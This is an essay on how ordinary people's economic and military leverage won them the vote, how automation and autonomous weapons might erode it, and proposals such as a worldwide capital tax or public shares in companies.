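In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote because they feared losing everything in a revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that he opposed votes for everyone and wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

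Britain had just been through two decades of riots when Grey's Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of voters to 813,000, which left about 23 million people without a vote. Parliament saw little need to go further until 1867, when a sharp recession and a riot in Hyde Park helped push through a second act. It raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and made working-class men the majority of voters in every urban constituency. In Sweden, Conservatives blocked giving all men the vote in 1917. They conceded a year later, after a revolution in Russia, unrest in Germany and mass protests by Swedish workers.

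The higher taxes and redistribution that the rich feared from poorer voters did come, though peacefully. British taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Sweden redistributed almost nothing before 1920 and a good deal afterwards.

The evidence that fear caused the reforms is mainly what politicians said at the time and how historians later interpreted it. Unrest was so common in nineteenth-century Europe that almost any reform would have followed some. But the rival explanations fit the record less well. If the ideas of Rousseau and Thomas Paine persuaded the elites, it is odd that those ideas took so much longer to work in Sweden and Germany than in Britain and France. Another theory is that party leaders extended the vote to win the new voters' support. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives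 passed the 1867 act, but it enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and they lost the next election.

### What a threat is worth

A simple bargain gives an idea of how much a threat of revolt can win. Suppose owners receive 100 a year. If the majority revolted and won, it would take over their property, but the fighting would destroy 40% of it, so the winners would get 60 a year. If a revolt succeeds with probability *p*, and failure costs the rebels nothing, it is worth 60*p* to them on average. Owners have to offer at least that much to prevent it:

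offer = 60 × p

If a revolt has a 50% chance of success, the offer has to be 30. Owners should be glad to pay it, because a revolt would cost them 50 on average.

Failed rebels usually do lose something, such as their liberty. If failure costs the majority 10, the offer becomes:

offer = 60 × p − 10 × (1 − p)

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Offer if failure costs nothing | Offer if failure costs 10 |
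|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 25 |
| 20% | 12 | 4 |
| 10% | 6 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last column, the offer reaches zero when a revolt's chance of success is about 14%, so people can lose this kind of leverage well before revolt becomes impossible.

A larger gain could make up for a lower chance of success. If automation raised the owners' income to 1,000, a revolt with a 5% chance of success would be worth 30, the same as a revolt with a 50% chance was worth before (again assuming rebels lost nothing by failing). But the rebels would need to be able to run what they captured. If the owners could lock the machines remotely, even a successful revolt might gain the rebels very little.

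### Why the rich gave votes and not just money

An offer of 30 a year can calm people only if they believe the owners will keep paying it. The danger of revolt rises and falls with events such as recessions and lost wars, and once it has passed, the owners have no reason to keep paying. This problem is central to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In their model, a revolt is possible only in some years, and *q* is the chance that any given year is one of them.

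To see why this matters, suppose people look ten years ahead. A revolt now, with a 50% chance of success, is worth 30 a year to them, or 300 in total. Owners can pay at most 40 in any year, because at higher tax rates they would move their income to where the state couldn't tax it. If they keep all the political power, they will pay only in dangerous years. The most that people can expect is therefore 40 now and, in each of the next nine years, a chance *q* of another 40:

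value of promises = 40 + 9 × q × 40

| What the majority gets | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|
| A revolt now | 300 |
| Payments in dangerous years, one year in ten | 76 |
| Payments in dangerous years, nine years in ten | 364 |
| The vote, and 40 every year | 400 |

If the threat of revolt is rare, even the largest possible payment is worth less to the majority than a revolt. Money now and the vote at the next crisis would still total only about 180. With the vote now, the majority can set the tax in quiet years too. The owners then keep 600 over the ten years, more than the 500 they could expect if they risked a revolt.

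Well-organised workers may therefore be less likely to get the vote. If they can threaten the owners nine years in ten, the owners' promises are credible, because the workers can nearly always enforce them. Payments of 33 in each dangerous year are then enough. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but democracy only in 1919.

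Elites can also hand over something that is hard to take back, such as land. A farmer who owns a field doesn't depend on next year's payment the way someone on a benefit does. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments were worried about communism at the time, and neither country became democratic until much later.

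### Armies of millions

A government that needs its people as soldiers has another reason to treat them well. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni describe how states began replacing mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century. To get people to accept fighting, elites provided more public services, took less for themselves and tried to make the population feel like one nation.

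Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, looked at what made such armies possible. They collected figures for 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. These are the averages for years in which the powers were at war:

| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
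| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of mass armies to the railway. Before railways, an army's food had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Armies first made major use of railways in 1859. Comparing each country with itself at other times, the researchers found that wartime forces were about two million larger after that date, and that the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. They found no detectable increase after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms.

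After 1970 the share fell by about as much as it had risen. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to cruise missiles and other precise long-range weapons. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners began to fear that such weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army westwards across Europe. This half of the argument is weaker, because the great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons also gave them a reason to keep smaller armies. The railway result is stronger, since countries with more track mobilised more people and governments mostly didn't build the extra track in expectation of war.

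Mass war also seems to have cost the rich money. Onorato and colleagues cite earlier research by two of them, Scheve and Stasavage, which linked the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes, which take a larger share of higher incomes. Other economists found that the richest people's share of income fell dramatically in the countries that took part. Fairness is one likely reason for the higher taxes, since a government that sends poor men to the trenches has trouble justifying rich men's profits from arms contracts. But these governments also needed huge sums quickly, which the rich could supply.

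The British tax figures above run to 1927, so part of the increase came after a war in which Britain conscripted millions of men. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of mass military service.

### Votes without armies, and armies without votes

Britain passed all three of its nineteenth-century reform acts before it introduced conscription in 1916, so men there evidently didn't need to be indispensable as soldiers to get the vote.

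Women's suffrage fits neither theory well. Some British suffragettes bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think they posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute the reform to changing values, and add that it did little to move money from rich to poor. So people can gain rights they couldn't have forced anyone to give them, though this is probably easier when the powerful lose little by it.

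Many undemocratic states have conscripted soldiers. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, more than a century before Germany became a democracy. Russia did so in 1874 under the tsar, and the Soviet Union also conscripted its people. Communist China has had conscription since 1953. Conscripts in such countries may still get something in return. Onorato and colleagues point out that the men who fought for the Chinese communists in the 1940s did so after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. But a ruler who needs soldiers can reward them with land, pensions or national glory without ever holding a free election.

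More encouragingly, Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. If democracy had depended mainly on mass armies, it should have weakened in both countries by the 1980s. Both governments still needed volunteers, though, as well as nearly everyone's work and taxes.

### The case that AI ends the dependence

Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad* begins by noting that widespread democracy is historically unusual. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Some ancient Greek cities were nearly democratic for a couple of centuries before that trend reversed.

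Garfinkel then builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's work to argue that industry gave the rich less to fear from democracy and made repression more dangerous. Landowners had a lot to fear from democracy, because a government can easily divide an estate among the people who farm it. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from educated workers, so they mind paying for schools less. But they have more to fear from angry crowds in cities, and unrest does more damage when production relies on long supply chains.

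Automation would undo both changes. Strikes would have no effect, governments wouldn't need conscripts, and machines might suppress protests better than police can. Voters would also ask for more, because most would live on welfare payments and could see that the owners' wealth had little to do with merit. They could take more of that wealth without disrupting production much, and the owners would gain nothing from a better educated public. Garfinkel pictures the period between industrialisation and full automation as a valley in which democracy exists.

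Garfinkel estimated a chance of about four in five that a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today, and warned readers not to take the number too seriously. That warning seems right. The long history of dictatorship is a good reason not to assume that democracy will last, but a few examples of reversed trends aren't enough to show how often trends reverse. Garfinkel also lists trends that didn't reverse, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. The theory about industry leaves out culture, and he concedes that many historical cases need some other explanation.

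Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that people with money, people with skills and manual workers have always depended on one another. Capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence, and a country's military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. They might withdraw to isolated palaces and stop thinking of other people as part of the same nation.

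Carvalho's historical examples include the samurai of Japan, superb swordsmen who lost their place in society soon after peasant conscripts with modern rifles could beat them. The rifle made peasants useful to the state and the samurai unnecessary. Autonomous weapons could make conscripts unnecessary in the same way.

Carvalho presents this as a possible catastrophe that deserves attention even if it is unlikely. While elections still decide who governs, politicians have a reason to support a basic income, because they need votes from people who don't work, as they already do from pensioners. The claim that elites would have no such reason is therefore too strong. Politicians lose that reason only when a ruler can ignore an election and stay in power, which requires people willing to use force or machines that can use it.

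### Who can use force

Every ruler so far has had to persuade other people to do the fighting, and those people sometimes refuse. When Germany's elite accepted democracy in 1918 and 1919, army units were in revolt and nobody could be sure of putting down a revolution. In the bargain above, *p* stays high largely because soldiers might change sides. Autonomous weapons lack the family ties that can make soldiers unwilling to fire on a crowd.

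A ruler with such weapons would still depend on the people who could control, repair or reprogram them, perhaps a few hundred instead of a few hundred thousand. Each would have a great deal of leverage, but a ruler can pay a few hundred people and watch them closely. They might also seize power themselves.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice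 of commander by January 7. The army is also setting up its own command, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

Even with these plans, the US government still needs soldiers. The new command is meant to bring together scattered drone programmes, and a human drone operator can still refuse an order. The memo also calls for military careers in robotics, so the Pentagon expects to need people. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to choose and strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not on a wide scale.

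Hegseth compared cheap drones to the English longbows that beat armoured French troops at Agincourt in 1415. If cheap weapons can defeat expensive ones, rebels might benefit as well, and the chance of a successful revolt might not fall as far as Garfinkel expects. But I would not count on this helping people without incomes.

 

A state with automated factories could build cheap weapons by the million, while people living on a benefit could buy only a few at a time.

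Creating the new command requires approval from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that if legislation doesn't arrive, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore go some way towards the new command before Congress votes on it, though Vincent doesn't suggest that this would be unlawful.

International rules are further off. On November 21, 2026, at UN-backed talks in Geneva, governments agreed to work out the elements of a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Seven countries, not led by any major military power, had proposed negotiating firm rules, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement, according to ABC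 News. The convention applies to armed conflicts but not to riots, so even a strong accord under it might leave a government free to use autonomous weapons against protesters at home.

### How long the vote could last without leverage

Garfinkel's theory is mostly about how countries become democratic, and staying democratic may be easier. People who have voted all their lives expect to go on doing so. Parties, judges and civil servants owe their positions to the system, and officers have sworn to defend it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that democracies will still be able to commit to peaceful redistribution after AI has transformed the economy. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who correctly saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating power but failed to foresee that democratic governments would build welfare states and avert the crisis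 he predicted.

The comparison with Marx is less reassuring if Acemoglu and Robinson are right about why those governments responded. Factory owners in Marx's time needed workers and feared them. Owners of automated factories might do neither, so the same institutions would have to work without the pressure that helped create them.

The earlier bargain gives a rough idea of how strong the institutions would have to be. Under democracy the owners keep 60 of their 100 a year. Suppose they abolished elections and the majority revolted. They would lose everything with probability *p* and otherwise keep the full 100, so on average they gain by abolishing elections if:

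100 × (1 − p) > 60

This holds whenever a revolt has less than a 40% chance of success. The vote was supposed to protect people in quiet years, but it is then no safer than the threat of revolt behind it, unless abolishing elections has other costs. Generals might refuse to help, officials might resign, and courts might void the new government's contracts. If revolt is hopeless, these costs must exceed 40 a year to protect the vote.

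Habit and loyalty may not be enough for that, but the figure depends on how much voters take. If machines became so productive that 1% of the owners' income could support everyone comfortably, and voters asked for no more, the owners would gain only 1 a year by abolishing elections, so even fairly weak institutions could survive. If voters took 80, as Garfinkel's argument suggests they might, the institutions would have to be twice as strong as in the example.

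The calculation also treats the owners as if they acted as one person, as Acemoglu and Robinson do. Real owners would each prefer somebody else to take the risk of a coup, just as each of the seven firms preferred the others to hold back on automation. This reluctance protects elections somewhat, but less so against a president or general who wants power for its own sake and would gain much more than a tax cut from a coup.

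Nobody knows how likely such an attempt would be in any given year, but small differences matter a great deal over a lifetime:

| Yearly chance that democracy ends | Chance it survives 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 1% |

Broad voting rights have collapsed within a few years in some countries and lasted for decades in others. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once the elite has granted it. They accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. French parties had had almost no time to form by 1851. Britain and the United States, by contrast,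 have kept holding elections for more than half a century since they ended conscription.

Old democracies are therefore probably much safer than new ones. But their record comes entirely from societies where governments needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. A judge's ruling against a president has force because officials obey it. If software did the officials' work, the ruling would have force only if the software carried out the court's orders and the president couldn't change the software.

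Acemoglu and Robinson observe in later work that groups with actual power today try to change political institutions to gain more legal power in the future. Owners of AI companies may do this, and so can everyone else, because most people can still vote and strike, and the army still consists of people like them. They could press now for laws that require several independent institutions to approve any domestic use of autonomous weapons, or that give the public a lasting claim on the income from capital. They would have much less bargaining power once machines did both the work and the fighting.

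## A proposed worldwide tax on capital

Taxing the owners of capital is one way to give the public a lasting claim on the income from it. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, a steep worldwide tax on capital will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Such a tax requires a state that still answers to its voters and can make owners pay.

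### Hammers and hands

The essay's title refers to a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that wealth accumulates in the same families until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks the pattern, because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A carpenter has only two hands, so a third hammer adds very little. When owners accumulate more capital than workers can use, their returns fall and wages rise. In rich countries, capital's share of income has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

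Economists measure how easily firms can swap workers for machines with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2. As owners accumulate capital, their share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have not been good replacements for workers in the American economy.

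To see the difference, suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60. The number of workers stays the same, and *m* is the number of machines as a multiple of the starting number. In a standard formula, output is:

with an elasticity of 0.5: output = 100 / (0.4/m + 0.6)

with an elasticity of 2: output = 100 × (0.4 × √m + 0.6)²

| Machines | Owners' income, elasticity 0.5 | Workers' income, elasticity 0.5 | Owners' income, elasticity 2 | Workers' income, elasticity 2 |
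|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 31 | 94 | 66 | 70 |
| 100 | 1 | 164 | 1,840 | 276 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 167 | 162,400 | 2,436 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners would stop building machines long before the last row, because continuing would ruin them. With an elasticity of 2, they have much less reason to stop, and their share rises from 40% to 98.5%. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to move the economy from the first case to the second.

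In the bottom right corner, workers get only 1.5% of income but earn 40 times as much as they did at the start. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could be very high under what they call full automation. Wages would keep rising with the number of machines unless a machine could do everything a worker does.

Most people would still own very little of what was growing. The richest 1% of Americans holds 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half holds 1%. An ordinary family's main asset is often its house, which can't be used to run a robot factory. Small savers also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

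### A tax of 2% a year

Suppose a fully automated economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 1,000, and all the income goes to the owners, giving them a 10% return. A yearly tax of 2% on capital would raise 20, a fifth of output. In the 2045 that Goldstein and Salib imagine, world output is about $72,000 per person, so a fifth of it would pay everyone about $14,400 a year. Taking all the profits of the AI companies would pay everyone between $40 and $1,300.

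For an owner who saves everything, the tax slows the growth of a fortune from 10% a year to 8%:

fortune next year = fortune × (1 + return − tax rate)

| Yearly tax on capital | Revenue, out of an output of 100 | $1 billion after 20 years | $1 billion after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $6.7 billion | $117 billion |
| 2% | 20 | $4.7 billion | $47 billion |
| 5% | 50 | $2.7 billion | $11 billion |
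| 10% | 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

A 2% tax could therefore support the public without stopping the fortune from growing. If everyone else's wealth grew by 5% a year, the untaxed fortune would double relative to it about every 15 years. A 2% tax on the largest fortunes would lengthen that to 25 years, and a 5% tax would keep the ratio constant. A flat tax would slow small fortunes as much as large ones, so Trammell and Patel want the rate to rise with wealth.

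They would tax large inheritances most heavily, because people seem to care less about what their heirs will have than about what they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. Like Garfinkel, they expect redistribution to become easier once machines do the work, because high taxes will no longer discourage hard work and inherited income seems less deserved than wages.

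A tax on what the rich spend would also raise money, but Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital, partly because they think "real power" will spread only if ownership of capital does. Keeping power spread out needs a much heavier tax than feeding everyone does.

### Who would really pay

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that workers could end up paying a tax on capital. He assumes that savers need a certain return to make waiting worthwhile, and will spend their money if they can't get it. When a government taxes capital, they invest less, and capital becomes scarcer until its pre-tax return has risen enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce less and their wages fall.

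For example, suppose an economy still needs workers, owners and workers each get half the income, and savers require a 10% return after tax. Output is √(20K), where K is the amount of capital.

| | No tax | 2% tax in every country |
|---|---|---|
| Return before tax | 10% | 12% |
| Capital | 500 | 347 |
| Output | 100 | 83 |
| Workers' wages | 50 | 42 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 7 |
| Owners' income after tax | 50 | 35 |

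Even if the government gave all the revenue to workers, they would end up with about 49, slightly less than before. International agreement doesn't help, because the tax is already the same everywhere and owners escape it by consuming part of their wealth instead of moving it abroad.

The result depends on savers insisting on a fixed return, which Albrecht presents only as a reasonable benchmark. The owners described earlier, who want rockets or data centres for their own sake, might keep investing at an 8% return, and they would then bear much more of the tax themselves.

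Albrecht also claims that Trammell and Patel are inconsistent, because capital that can grow so easily can also shrink easily when taxed. This is too strong for a fully automated economy, where capital grows without limit only if its return always stays above what savers demand. If machines always earn 10% and savers would settle for 4%, a 2% tax on capital leaves savers 8%, so they keep building machines. The tax also can't push down wages, because there are none left.

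The tax slows growth in that economy. If owners save all their income and the public spends all the tax revenue, output after 50 years is 4,690 with the tax and 11,739 without it. But the public's fifth of the smaller output is 938 a year, and without the tax people who own nothing would get no share of output.

Albrecht's argument matters more before full automation, a period that could last decades. He doubts that labour's share will ever reach zero, partly because fast progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top, a machine has to earn 33% a year to be worth building. Owners stop adding machines once there are enough to push the return below that, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%. Taxing capital heavily at that stage could lower the wages of people who still depended on them. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek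 and Lockwood, who favour taxing consumption during this period and turning to capital later if AI systems use up a lot of output for purposes other than human consumption.

### Whether there would be any property to tax

Ben Thompson isn't sure there would be a problem to solve. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he argues that robots able to do every job could do every job for everybody, so it might not matter who owned them. He also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. If goods became that abundant, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably.

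Robots that could look after everyone will do so only if whoever directs them wants that, and land and energy could remain scarce. Thompson's doubt about property law is harder to answer, but it should not reassure the public much, because a society with robots might rewrite the law either to give everyone a share of them, much as South Korea's land reform gave land to farmers, or to give them all to one ruler. The outcome would depend on who had power when the law changed.

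In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that inequality would grow without limit if Trammell and Patel's assumptions held, but he disputes those assumptions. They assume that people survive, that people rather than AI systems own most of the capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it, and that somebody will enforce property claims of any size. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems, if they could own property, would earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything.

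If people did stay in control, Zvi thinks a very small tax would be enough to make everyone rich, which is right if output grows enough. If output and capital in the example both grew a hundredfold, a 0.2% tax on capital would raise 200 a year, twice the economy's original output. Zvi sees nothing wrong with one person owning a galaxy while another merely has a long and comfortable life. But a 0.2% tax would do almost nothing to limit the political power of great wealth, which Zvi accepts people have good reason to fear.

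Zvi also points out that once people have no leverage, anything they receive is charity, whether from a government or a rich person. Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they can cause damage, as well as because they are needed. They think a society might, with some imagination, keep enough of that power widely shared to give everyone a say in its laws. A commenter who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that the weapons they had in mind, such as engineered viruses, endanger people far more than they endanger machines. The commenter added that a state would want to reduce any population that could threaten it in this way. Giving everyone access to dangerous weapons does seem a poor way to secure their incomes.

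### Taxes, shares and permits

Growiec and colleagues compare the capital tax with several other ways of sharing the income from machines. Most of these, unlike a tax per automated task, aim to share the proceeds of automation rather than slow it.

The main alternative is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in companies. A public stake of 20% in all the capital in the example would pay 20 a year, the same as the 2% tax, and its income would grow with the economy. A basic income also has to grow to keep up, but only the government can raise it. If the payment stayed at 20 while output grew by 8% a year, it would shrink from 20% of output to 4% in 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby to delay increases.

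The government could build up such a stake without cash by requiring every company to issue new shares to the public each year, equal to 2% of the company. The public would own a fifth of all companies after about 11 years without taking any money out of them. But people couldn't be allowed to sell their shares, or many would soon have none, like the Kuwaitis who sold their rights to new shares.

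A token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, would be useful only for a while. Growiec and colleagues expect software to become plentiful while the chips and robots that run it remain scarce, so most of the income would go to whoever owned the hardware. They think taxing computing equipment and robots directly makes more sense. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the state cap how many robots and chips companies can make, auction permits for them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building them, which makes the charge harder to dodge.

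| Instrument | Who owns the machines afterwards | How owners might avoid or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | The same owners | Invest abroad, understate its value or keep payments low |
| Public shares in companies | Partly the public | Start new companies outside the scheme |
| Permits for robots and chips | The same owners | Build in secret or in a country without permits |
| Token tax | The same owners | Charge less for AI and more for something else |
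| Tax on land and energy | The same owners | Hard to avoid, but it may raise little |
| Tax on consumption | The same owners | Put off spending until the tax falls |

The great advantage of taxing land and other natural resources is that owners can't move them abroad. But a government can't collect more than the resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at no more than about 5% of income today. In the example, such a tax could raise at most 5, compared with 20 from a 2% tax on capital. It could raise more if data centres and people began competing for scarce land and energy, as in some of the earlier examples.

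### Machines a government can reach

Owners rarely have to move a machine to avoid a tax, because they can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the income. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much as the first in about eight years. At 10% this takes a little over four years, and at 100% it takes less than one, so fast growth makes capital more mobile. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a country where owners stopped replacing them would lose about half the value of its chips in two years.

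This tempts countries to undercut one another. Say two countries each have 500 in capital and a 2% tax, so each collects 10. If one cuts its rate to 1.5% and attracts 400 from the other, it collects 13.5 and the other collects 2. The other country then has a strong reason to match the cut. If it does, and the capital splits evenly again, each collects 7.5. They can repeat this until they collect very little, much as the seven competing firms automated away their own profits.

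Today a country needs workers to make use of capital, which limits how much a small tax haven can attract. Trammell and Patel expect that limit to disappear when robot factories can run anywhere, possibly at sea or in space. They also worry that a haven that had attracted most of the world's robots might be too rich, or too well armed, for other countries to pressure. Such pressure helped to end Swiss banking secrecy after the United States passed a law in 2010 that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America.

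Capital is easier to tax than this suggests. A data centre is a large building that needs a power line and a steady supply of chips. A government can inspect it, measure its electricity use, and cut it off or seize it if the owner refuses to pay. The government can't make the owner build another, but it can tax the existing one and restrict how much money leaves the country. Zvi notes that capital controls exist and that powerful countries can impose their will on weaker ones.

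Governments might also be able to use the supply of new chips to influence future investment. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC. While that remains true, the governments that control those companies' exports could refuse to supply countries that didn't tax capital. An agreement among a few governments might then work almost as well as a worldwide one, provided they could resist exempting themselves. Enforcing the tax this way would get harder once robots could build chip factories anywhere.

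Enforcing the tax looks difficult but possible for a group of powerful states that wanted to do it. Zvi doubts they would want to once voters had no economic or military importance.

### Whether owners can buy the outcome

The economist Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI will do more harm in today's United States than it would have in the 1950s or 1960s, when incomes were more equal, taxes more progressive and regulation stronger. He says concentrated wealth is both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital. Untaxed fortunes grow faster, and their owners can then spend more on keeping taxes low. Krugman allows that the damage from AI might provoke voters to push back.

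Californians rejected a tax on capital in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires a one-time 5% tax on most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies. Opponents said it would drive the rich out of the state (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Billionaires spent $378 million against it (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*), and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The union SEIU-UHW plans to try again in 2028.

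A 5% tax on a fortune of $8 billion comes to $400 million, so the whole campaign against the measure cost less than one such owner stood to pay. A few people who each have that much to lose from a tax will find it worth spending enormous sums to stop it. Far more people would have gained from the measure, but each had much less at stake.

It is less clear that the money decided the result. The proposal divided Democrats, and a single state is the worst place to try such a tax, because a billionaire can leave California without leaving the country. Zvi, who thinks a worldwide wealth tax is feasible if the main powers want one, predicted that the Californian version would destroy San Francisco as a centre of technology. Californians also weren't against taxing the rich in general, since they approved a tax on high incomes in the same election (LAist, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters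 sent mixed signals with ballot measures*, 2026).

An income tax is a poor substitute for a tax on capital when most wealth consists of growing companies. An owner whose shares rise in value by $1 billion in a year may have very little income to tax if they don't sell any.

The AI industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections to Congress, with disappointing results. Super PACs are groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Other published totals differ because they count different things:

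| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $29 million | Direct spending on candidates by groups that favour the AI industry, up to late October |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides of the argument over regulation |
| Over $180 million | Money that AI companies and a few leading figures gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

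The lowest figure comes from *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), the $180 million from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026), and the combined figure from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

AI companies and investors were on both sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, though the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

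In November, the most the AI industry spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

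These defeats show that money can backfire when voters care about an issue and know who is paying. They are weaker evidence about issues that voters aren't following. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. White describes how cryptocurrency groups give smaller sums to candidates who are sure to win, to reward their loyalty. Such gifts may influence how those candidates treat a tax bill in committee.

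The owners who funded the AI super PACs also weren't fighting a tax on capital. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $20 billion a year under a 2% tax, about 250 times what all the AI super PACs spent. Owners who disagree about safety rules might find it much easier to agree to oppose such a tax.

### Claims that might outlast people's leverage

Voters could try to write a tax or a public stake into law now, while employers and governments still need them. But voters can also use the law to block such a tax. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Californian voters rejected the billionaire tax and passed a measure that makes it much harder to introduce one in future. A similar measure could protect a public stake from later governments, but only if those governments obeyed it.

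A public stake would probably last longer than a tax. A government has to collect a tax every year from people who would rather not pay, and it can let them fall behind on payments without repealing the tax. Shares are already their holders' property, so to cancel them, large owners would have to weaken the law that protects their own shares. Norway's fund is a public stake, though the state holds it. If citizens held the shares and their voting rights themselves, a new government couldn't take control of them simply by winning office.

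Even if the public kept its whole stake, owners could still shrink its share of total capital by putting new business into companies where the public has no stake. Suppose the public holds 20% of companies that own 90% of all capital, and so 18% of the total. If those companies grow by 5% a year and the rest grow by 10%, the public's share of the total falls to about 9% in 50 years. A scheme would therefore have to cover new and private companies too, and somebody would have to keep enforcing that.

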